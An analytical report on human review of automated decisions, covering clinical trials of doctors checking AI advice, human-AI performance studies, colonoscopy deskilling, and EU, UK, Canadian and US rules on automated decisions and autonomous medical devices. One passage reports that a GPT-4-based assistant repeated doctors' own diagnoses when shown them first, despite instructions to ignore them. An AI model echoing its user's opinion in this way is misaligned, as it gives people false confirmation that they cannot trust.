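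Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the cues helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. No group received sound advice, so the trial can't show how much of the loss from bad advice the cues prevented. The gain is about half the 14-point gap in the first trial, but the two trials used different models and physicians.

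The physicians saw both cues together, so the separate effect of each cue is also unknown. The traffic light probably had the larger effect, because a benchmark figure is the same for every case and doctors cannot use it to identify which recommendation to doubt.

The traffic light works only if the other models detect the error. In the trial, people had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models may have learned the same mistake from similar medical texts. The light would then be green for wrong advice, giving the doctor one more reason to accept it.

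### Whether the doctor or the AI should answer first

One way to prevent anchoring is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the system's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this order and the reverse with 70 US doctors, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. A customised version of GPT-4 suggested diagnoses and next steps, and could then compare its suggestions with the doctor's.

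In one group, doctors saw the AI's opinion first. In the other, they first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted their answers and the case into the system, read its opinion, and revised or kept their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors, with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors, with AI as first opinion | 85% |
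| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with either order than with conventional resources. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, and this difference was statistically significant.

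The 75% baseline is the average of the first answers given by the doctors who then got a second opinion, not by a separate group. Some of their seven-point improvement may therefore come from looking at the case again, which they could have done without AI.

Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and the AI alone scored 87%, so seeing its output first carried little risk. With a less accurate system, the order might matter much more. Even here, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after the second opinion, though they rose in 52.

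The doctors' answers also influenced the model's. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of cases when the AI received the doctor's answers first, compared with 3% when it did not. Instructions to ignore those answers did not always work. When the AI agrees with a doctor, it may therefore be repeating her own opinion. Developers can fix this by having the model produce its answer before it receives the doctor's and show it to her afterwards.

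### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

In the Everett trial, doctors with AI scored no better than the AI alone, which is a common result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, expressing each difference in standard deviations to combine tests with different scoring. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

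The second average combines very different results. In experiments where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one example from Vaccaro and colleagues, a research team used the same design and equally accurate AI for two tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
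|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who knows birds can reject the AI's bad suggestions and accept its useful ones. Most people are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so when they overrule the AI, they often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

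This complicates the case for human oversight, because organisations often adopt a system because it is more accurate than their staff. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the arrangements studied, as they do under prior review. Where the system is more accurate than the reviewer, average accuracy gives no reason to let her overrule it. But average accuracy counts all errors equally. A reviewer who lowers it slightly could still be worth having if she catches the few errors that would do the most harm.

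Later work on language models and other generative AI has found much the same. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report on 420 papers, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Individual figures may be wrong, but the general pattern is believable because it agrees with the earlier review, which people did themselves.

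In the newer analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This is weak evidence for deferral over having a person review everything, because the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier results are too pessimistic because participants had no chance to learn. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any such feedback.

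Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the true effect could be zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so something else may explain the difference. An effect of feedback is plausible, because a wrong answer can come with a convincing explanation, and people learn which explanations to believe only by finding out how the cases turned out.

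In practice, reviewers often don't find out whether their decisions were right. A radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for two years, and a benefits officer may never hear that a tribunal reversed a decision she approved. Experience will not make them better reviewers unless their organisation tells them how their cases turned out.

### Loss of skill

If catching errors depends on skill at the task, reviewers have to keep that skill while software does more of the work. The best-known evidence on this comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. In late 2021 they began using software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software ran only on some days.

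Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

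This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

The researchers could not adjust for everything. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that they did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which could greatly affect detection. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have looked less carefully because they were busier. The true increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 examinations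 at each centre after the software arrived.

The consequences for patients are also uncertain. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 and 0.062), so most of the growths they missed may have been less dangerous ones.

If the software did cause the fall, it seems more likely to have changed the doctors' habits than to have "deskilled" them. Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Zhou mentions an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when detection software was on. Doctors used to waiting for the software to mark a growth could carry that habit into the days when it is off. A habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill, but trainees who have always worked with the software may never acquire the skill, and the Polish study included no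 trainees.

The study also raises a problem for trials of the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors in the comparison groups used the software on other days, that may have lowered their detection rate and made the benefit look too large. Zhou doubts that anyone can tell whether this happened without examining how each trial assigned its doctors.

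Zhou calls for prospective trials. A convincing replication would randomly assign some doctors to use the software and others to work without it for several months. It would then test both groups without the software and record their workload and examination times.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, whose 2021 article the previous section cited, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when officials obey them. These rules let a government use an algorithm if a person supervises it. People are poor at that kind of supervision, so the requirement offers little protection, but it makes the system look safe, which helps a flawed system win approval. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software vendor can blame the reviewer, who had little control over either.

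When the state reviewed the MiDAS fraud findings that involved staff, it found that nearly half were wrong. If the law had required staff involvement, the agency could have said it had complied in every one of those cases. The staff would have been formally responsible for errors that came mostly from averaged wage figures.

Poor review is not inevitable, because organisations can design review well and test it. In Kenya, officers left far fewer red alerts unresolved once Penda Health began coaching them. The cues in the second Pakistani trial improved physicians' answers. Results from crowd workers judging hotel reviews are weak evidence of what a trained reviewer with time and good records could do.

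That reply answers the claim that people are bad at oversight, but not Green's objection to the rules. A rule that requires only a person somewhere in the process doesn't require coaching, good records or a test. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and put both to democratic review. He and the defenders of well-designed review agree that evidence is needed, but he would not let an agency use the system without it, while most defenders of oversight would let the agency start and improve the review later. For decisions that can leave a family without income, Green has the better argument, because the people affected would be harmed by mistakes made while the review was being improved.

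### What effective review requires

An independent first judgement is the most direct protection against anchoring, but a reviewer who decides every case from scratch saves no time. An office with a large caseload could instead hide the system's answer in a random one in 20 cases. The reviewer would then have to keep up her own skills, and the office would learn how often she and the system disagree when she judges independently.

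Reviewers also need enough time to investigate a case and information the system did not have. The Dutch officials who received high-risk childcare claims were not told why the claims had been scored that way. They could have checked the claim itself with bank records or a call to the childcare provider.

An official who finds the same fault in five files needs the authority to halt the whole batch, or her colleagues will go on approving the rest. Managers also have to remove the penalty for disagreeing with the system. They can do this by judging each decision to overrule it on the reasons available at the time, and by not setting targets for how often reviewers agree with it.

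Planting errors is a way to test whether any of this works. Airport security software already does this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A benefits office could add false debts to a reviewer's queue and remove them before any letter goes out. If the reviewer catches 40 out of 100, her true rate is probably between 30% and 50%, which is precise enough for the break-even calculation in the previous section. With 20 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would be about 20% to 60%.

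Reviewers who expect planted errors stay more alert. This is good for the people affected, but it means that a test with planted errors overstates how well reviewers would do without it. The test also covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed gives them feedback most of them never get.

Many organisations would find it easier to monitor how often reviewers overrule the system. A rate near zero is a warning sign, but a higher rate is little evidence that reviewers are catching the errors. The table compares two reviewers who each overrule 208 of 10,000 decisions by a system that is wrong in 4% of cases. The first is the reviewer from the earlier examples, and the second picks cases at random.

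| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions overruled | 208 | 208 |
| Errors corrected | 160 | About 8 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 48 | About 200 |
| Errors left after review (out of 400 before) | 288 | About 592 |

To tell the two apart, someone has to re-examine a sample of the decisions each reviewer overruled and a sample of those she approved. A sudden change in one reviewer's override rate is more informative than the rate itself. If it drops from 2% to 0.1% while her colleagues' rates stay the same, the system has probably not improved, and her manager should find out whether she has too many cases or has stopped reading them.

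## What the law requires before a machine may decide about a person

Most laws on automated decisions specify which decisions need a human reviewer, but few require an organisation to measure whether its reviewers catch errors. The laws use different criteria to decide when oversight is needed. EU and UK data protection law bases this on the decision's effect on the person, the EU's AI Act on the sector, and Canada on a score of each system's likely impact. California reserves certain types of decision for people.

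A hard case shows how much each rule requires in practice. A benefits official receives 1,000 recommendations to stop a payment. She approves all of them in her own name in under an hour and a half, spending about five seconds on each and weighing none of them.

### Effect on the person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main law on personal data since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them to a similar degree. Stopping a benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The regulation's examples of similar effects are the automatic refusal of an online loan and recruitment with no human involvement. Article 22 covers fixed-rule software as well as AI.

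An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person explicitly consents.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. These exceptions replace prior review with a form of appeal, which protects only people who use it. In the US inspector general's figures on nursing care, patients and their providers appealed 18% of denials.

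A benefits office will usually need the second exception, authorisation by law. A family has no contract with the state for its child benefit, and its consent means little when it could lose the money by refusing. Parliament therefore has to authorise automated suspensions and decide how strong the safeguards will be.

The GDPR is stricter about health data. Even under one of the exceptions, software may not decide on the basis of such data unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. In breast screening, if software cleared a scan that no radiologist would ever read, a court could well treat that as a decision with a significant effect, because the software could miss a cancer. The programme would then need either each woman's explicit consent or a specific law.

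### When a score is already the decision

Many organisations buy a score from another company and have their own staff make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score, and it described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

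The court rejected SCHUFA's reading and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to, carrying out or ending a contract. Under SCHUFA's reading, the lender would have been responsible for a decision that only the agency could explain, and the agency would have had no duty to explain it. The court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation that breaks it is at fault from the first decision, whether or not anyone objects.

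If the same reasoning applied to the benefits official, the software's recommendation would count as the decision even though she approved it. This would extend the ruling, which concerned a contract and a score from a separate company, but the court read "decision" broadly enough to make the extension plausible. It is less clear how much reliance is too much. If a lender follows 95% of the scores it buys, its staff may be approving them unread, or they may be checking carefully and finding that the scores are usually right.

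The ruling would also leave some scores outside Article 22. The Dutch childcare model, for example, selected families for officials to investigate but did not decide whether those families would lose their benefit. A court would have to decide whether an investigation alone affects a family seriously enough for Article 22 to apply.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what people can find out about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that actually produced her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be acceptable to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the outcome. A company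 that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

Such an explanation can make an appeal much more effective. An Australian told only that she owed A$5,525 would have had to guess the error. If the department had told her that it divided her annual earnings by 26, she could have seen at once that this was wrong because she had worked only half the year. However, the GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions covered by Article 22, so an organisation may avoid the duty to explain if it persuades a court that its reviewers are genuinely involved.

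### The proposal to recast Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package it presented as simplification. The new text would list the same three situations in which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of describing a right not to be subject to them. It would also say that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

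The case for this change depends on how strictly to read "necessary". Data protection authorities have said that automation is not necessary if the organisation could achieve the same goal by effective, less intrusive means. A person could, in principle, decide almost any loan application, so a very strict reading would make the contract exception almost useless. Business groups want the law clarified so that an online lender knows whether it may approve loans automatically. Its customers would keep the right to have a human intervene.

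*Beyond Simplification*, by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, argues that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. It says this would give organisations much more discretion and could make automation the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban.

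The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because "you may do this only in three situations" and "you may not do this except in three situations" permit exactly the same things. The wording could still matter in borderline cases, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The change to the meaning of "necessary" is more serious. Suppose a lender receives 50 applications a day and has staff who could easily read them. Under the strict reading, the lender would struggle to show that it needs software to decide alone. Under the proposal, having those staff would no longer count against it, and it is hard to see what the necessity test would still rule out.

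The change would make little difference to benefits, which do not depend on a contract.

### Where the reform stands

As early reports correctly stated at the time, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had dropped the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the "architecture" of Article 22 from the Council's first compromise text.

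An amendment returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note on the second draft, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition, the three exceptions and the right not to be subject to automated decisions. The looser test of necessity remains in recital 38, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret a law. According to the note, an organisation relying on a contract should not have to show that the decision could only be made by automated means.

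The Council therefore rejected the structural change but kept much of what would matter to a lender. A recital cannot override the article it introduces, so courts would have more freedom to limit the effect of what was kept than under the Commission's version. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note on the fourth draft, recorded no change to the article or the recital since the third draft. It does not list automated decisions among the draft's main simplifications of the GDPR, perhaps because so little of the original proposal remained.

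The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* covers personal data, cookies and research but does not mention automated decisions. Other parts of the text had changed since June. For example, the October position includes an article on processing personal data for AI that the June draft had left out, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The June note is therefore good evidence of the Council's direction but does not prove its final wording on Article 22. That wording can be checked in the position itself, document ST 14756/2026.

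The European Parliament had not adopted its own position by late October, according to The Paypers. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions. The original Article 22 remains the law until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

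### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally let software make significant decisions on its own if they provide safeguards. They have to tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a human intervene. The older, stricter approach still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

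This goes much further than the Commission's proposal, because an organisation no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law before it automates a decision. Under the Act, suspending Child Benefit on the basis of flight and payroll records would not require prior review, while a disability benefit decision based on medical records would face the stricter rule. An error in either case could cost a family the same income for the same number of weeks, so the type of data is a poor guide to the harm an error would do.

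The UK Act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the GDPR does, as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether there was such involvement has to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on which arrangements count as meaningful. They could use that power to rule out token review, or to approve arrangements that a court would have rejected.

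### A list of high-risk sectors

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk. These include using it to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim public benefits; to hire or dismiss people; to score credit; to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance; and to help judges apply the law. The Act also treats AI in many regulated products as high-risk, including medical devices that need an outside safety assessment. It exempts AI built solely for scientific research.

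The Act puts much diagnostic software in the same legal class as benefit decisions, while most software for choosing experiments falls outside it. This fits the evidence on errors better than the popular division between beneficial and risky uses, because a missed tumour and a wrongful suspension of benefits both harm an identifiable person. The weakness of the Act's approach is that experiments can also be dangerous, and laboratories have to look to other laws for those risks.

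The Act's list of AI uses can also miss the systems that have done the most damage, because the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The Dutch childcare model learned from past claims, so a similar system would be on the list today. Robodebt's income averaging would not be, and HMRC's data match probably would not be either, though each wrongly cut off or charged thousands of people. Someone who loses a benefit because of a fixed rule has to rely on data protection law and the ordinary law governing public authorities.

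Article 14 of the Act sets out what human oversight of a high-risk system involves. Developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is not working properly;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

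The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This covers much of what good reviewers need, but it sets no minimum for the time they have or the number of errors they must catch. Knowing about automation bias also gives reviewers little protection against it. In the first Pakistani trial, wrong advice misled many physicians despite their training.

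The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require a similar check for benefit decisions.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in a separate part of the omnibus package, which the Council adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The duties for uses on the list now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main EU-wide rule on whether software may take these decisions alone.

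### Canada's impact score

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to most federal departments. Before a department starts using a system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers the decision, the software, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a score, and that score, as a share of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies.

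| Level | Expected impact | Score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | Up to 25% | Software |
| II | Moderate, likely to be reversible and short-term | 26–50% | Software |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | 51–75% | A person |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | 76–100% | A person |

Suppose a Canadian department wants to stop child benefit automatically when travel records suggest that a family has left the country. The system could belong at Level II, because the department can restore the money after a mistake, or at Level III, because the family may fall behind on rent in the meantime. If the department's answers to the impact assessment score 56% of the maximum, the system is at Level III, and a person must make each final decision.

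The questionnaire also gives points for precautions, such as checking the quality of the data, consulting experts and setting up a way for people to challenge decisions. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can reduce its impact score by 15%:

56% × 0.85 = 47.6%

The system is now at Level II, so software may stop the payments by itself. The reduction can bring any system that scores between 51% and about 59% down to Level II.

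This makes some sense because a fast appeal leaves less harm for prior review to prevent. But 15% is a rule of thumb, and a department can get it without showing that its appeals are fast. The score also does not depend on a measured error rate. Two systems could both score 56% even if one is wrong in 1% of cases and the other in 30%, although review is far more useful for the second.

The department scores its own system, so it has an incentive to describe the harm as brief and reversible. It has to publish the result, so outsiders can at least dispute the answers.

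In other respects, the directive is broader than the AI Act. It covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, including systems that only assist an official. It also requires departments to consult their lawyers from the planning stage. For a scheme like Robodebt, early legal advice could have mattered more than a review of each debt, if officials had acted on it.

### Decisions reserved for people

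Some US states have taken a narrower approach and barred software from making particular decisions. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use software when they review requests for care, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

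The ban is aimed at decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer can probably still let software approve straightforward requests. That leaves reviewers more time for possible denials, which is sensible if wrongly denying care does more harm than wrongly paying for it.

SB 1120 also prohibits insurers from basing a decision solely on data about groups of patients. That would rule out denying care based only on how long similar patients had needed it, which is what critics say UnitedHealth did with nH Predict. However, federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped the patients in that lawsuit.

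Arizona passed a similar law that took effect in July 2026. An insurer's medical director must individually review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgement, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This wording covers advice from colleagues as well as software, so it would help even if doctors defer to any confident advice, not only a machine's.

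In September 2026 California adopted a law against firing workers based on AI decisions alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject, SB 7, in October 2025. Such a ban raises the question of what a manager must contribute for a decision not to count as AI's alone. SB 7 would have required an employer that relied mainly on software to have a person review its output and gather other relevant information. Under such a rule, a manager reviewing a warehouse worker's low productivity score would also have to find out whether the worker had been ill or the scanner had been faulty.

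California's privacy regulator has broader rules for significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending and health care, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A business is exempt from the rules on automated decisions only if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must tell people that it uses the technology, explain it on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

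A law that names the decisions it covers is easy to understand. A patient in California can tell whether a clinician had to decide her case, without having to work out whether the decision's effect on her was "similarly significant". But legislators tend to act after a scandal, so people may have no protection from kinds of decisions that have not yet caused one.

### Whether five seconds of review counts

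The benefits official's review would almost certainly fail the GDPR's test. Under guidance first adopted by the EU's data protection authorities in 2017, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Nobody can do that for 1,000 families in 83 minutes. Legally, the software made the decisions alone, so the office would need one of the three exceptions.

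A Dutch court has applied similar reasoning to real dismissals. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over alleged fraud and said that its staff had made the decisions. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it in 2023 because Uber had not shown that its staff's role was more than symbolic. For example, it had not explained the staff's qualifications. Uber had to produce this evidence, which matters because drivers cannot see what happens in its offices.

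| Rule | Would the official's approval count as human involvement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Almost certainly not | She did not consider the relevant data |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably not | Involvement must be meaningful, though ministers can define this |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Unclear | She could override the system, but nobody could call her oversight effective |
| Canada's directive, Level III | Possibly | A person did make the final decision, at least formally |
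| California's SB 1120, for an insurer's physician | No | The physician must consider the patient's history and circumstances |
| California's privacy rules, for a business | No | The reviewer must analyse the output and other information |

SB 1120 addresses the case most directly because it lists what the reviewer must consider. A physician who denied 1,000 requests in 83 minutes could not plausibly claim to have considered each patient's history. An insurer whose doctors denied claims in batches, as the Cigna complaint alleges, could meet a requirement for a doctor's signature much more easily than this kind of rule.

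A drawback of the stricter definitions of human involvement is that an organisation can gain by adding a reviewer and claiming that its decisions are no longer automated. Under the GDPR, the UK Act and California's privacy rules, the main safeguards for automated decisions apply only when no person is meaningfully involved. If nobody challenges the organisation's claim, the people affected lose their right to an explanation and to human intervention, and benefit very little from the added reviewer.

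Canada's directive and the AI Act avoid this problem because their duties apply whether or not an official signs the decision. The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, even if a person made the final choice. But both are vaguer about what the reviewer has to do. A stronger law would set its duties according to the stakes, as Canada tries to do, and specify what the reviewer must consider, as SB 1120 does.

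At ten minutes per case, the official would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to review her 1,000 decisions properly. An office that cannot spare that time would do better to admit that its decisions are automated, because token review gives families neither a careful decision nor the safeguards required for automated ones. The office would then have to provide those safeguards, and the official could spend her time on doubtful cases and fast appeals.

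Even a well-written test is hard to apply, because the organisation holds the evidence, which is easy to misread. Logs can show that an official spent five seconds on a file, but the time a decision needs depends on the task. A radiologist can read an easy mammogram in well under a minute. A 100% approval rate is also ambiguous, because a careful reviewer checking a very accurate system may find nothing to correct in her first few hundred cases.

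Planted errors would give a court or regulator better evidence. If the office put 50 false recommendations in the official's queue and she approved them all, she would very probably be catching fewer than about 6% of such errors. None of the laws described here expressly requires this test, but a regulator could ask for the results whenever an organisation claims that its reviewers are meaningfully involved, and treat the decisions as automated if the organisation has none.

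## Medical systems that act without a doctor

Some medical systems work without a human reviewer. The first that American regulators authorised has been checking the eyes of people with diabetes since 2018. Newer ones adjust treatment or renew prescriptions, and regulators are still deciding how much evidence to require before doctors stop checking each case.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

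Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, though early treatment prevents most of the vision loss. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye checks, but many miss them because the checks require visiting a specialist.

IDx-DR, from the US company IDx, moved the check for retinopathy into ordinary clinics. A member of staff photographs both eyes, and the software either detects more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye doctor, or recommends another test in 12 months. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first device the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

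IDx had first run a prospective trial with 900 people at ten primary care sites. It set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance. An independent reading centre judged the same eyes from more detailed images. Among the 819 people with complete results, the software reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. About 24% of these people had more than mild disease. For every 1,000 people like them, the software would miss about 31 who had it and refer about 70 who did not.

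No doctor checks the negative results, so each of them is an automated decision. This is defensible because the software looks for only one disease and cannot start a treatment. A specialist examines everyone it refers and corrects the false alarms. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a patient it misses has a fair chance of a correct result a year later. Some of the 31 would otherwise never have had an eye check.

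IDx also accepted liability for the software's errors and bought malpractice insurance. A clinic doctor who has not read the photographs is therefore not responsible for those errors, and the company has a financial reason to find out how often the software is wrong.

IDx now trades as Digital Diagnostics and sells the software as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has authorised similar products from other companies. Payment for such software is still unsettled. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, reports that in July Medicare's administrators proposed a separate payment category for clinical software from 2027. It would cover 21 billing codes, including retinal screening for diabetes. The firm warns that a fee for each use could increase spending without a clear benefit to patients, because one more test costs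 the maker almost nothing.

### The line between advice and a medical device

Software that reads retinal photographs is plainly a medical device. Software that advises a doctor is harder to classify. Under a US law of 2016, it falls outside the FDA's device rules if it meets four conditions, which the agency explains in guidance it revised in January 2026:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
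- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A mammogram model fails the first condition, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third. A tool like AI Consult, which gives a clinician a reason with each alert, might meet all four.

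The FDA previously treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. In the January revision, the agency says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition depends on what the professional is able to do, but professionals often don't do it, as the first Pakistani trial showed. A product can therefore escape regulation because of a human check that nobody has tested. Requiring makers to show that doctors reject their software's bad recommendations would be a better safeguard, but makers would then have to run the kind of study that the exemption spares them.

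The FDA has also cleared diabetes software from UpDoc, a US company, that goes beyond advice and carries out a clinician's plan. A Stanford University trial published in 2023 tested this approach in 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to adjust their insulin. For half of them, a voice assistant asked about their blood sugar and told them when to change the dose, following a clinician's rules. These patients took a median of 15 days to reach a suitable dose, while the median patient in the comparison group had not reached one after eight weeks. With 16 people in each group, the trial could show that the method worked faster, but it was too small to rule out rare, dangerous doses.

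In this arrangement, the clinician considers the patient's case in advance and approves the rules for changing the dose rather than each change. An ethics committee approves the rules of an adaptive trial in much the same way. The patient's safety then depends on the limits in the plan, such as a maximum dose and a blood sugar reading at which the software must contact the clinic.

### Rating risk by independence and harm

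On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's alert, describes the paper's main proposal, a grid with two axes. Risk rises along one axis as the software goes from giving information to acting by itself, and along the other as the consequences of relying on a wrong output get worse.

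The table places four tools on the grid. The placements are illustrative and not the FDA's.

| Tool | What the software does | What a wrong output could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering a question about a headache | Gives information | Death from an untreated bleed around the brain |
| AI Consult in Kenyan clinics | Recommends an action to a clinical officer | A serious illness that the officer misses |
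| UpDoc's diabetes software | Acts within a clinician's plan | Dangerously low blood sugar, if it raises an insulin dose too far |
| Nolla Health's acne app in Utah | Chooses a cream and sends the prescription to a pharmacy | Redness, dryness or peeling skin |

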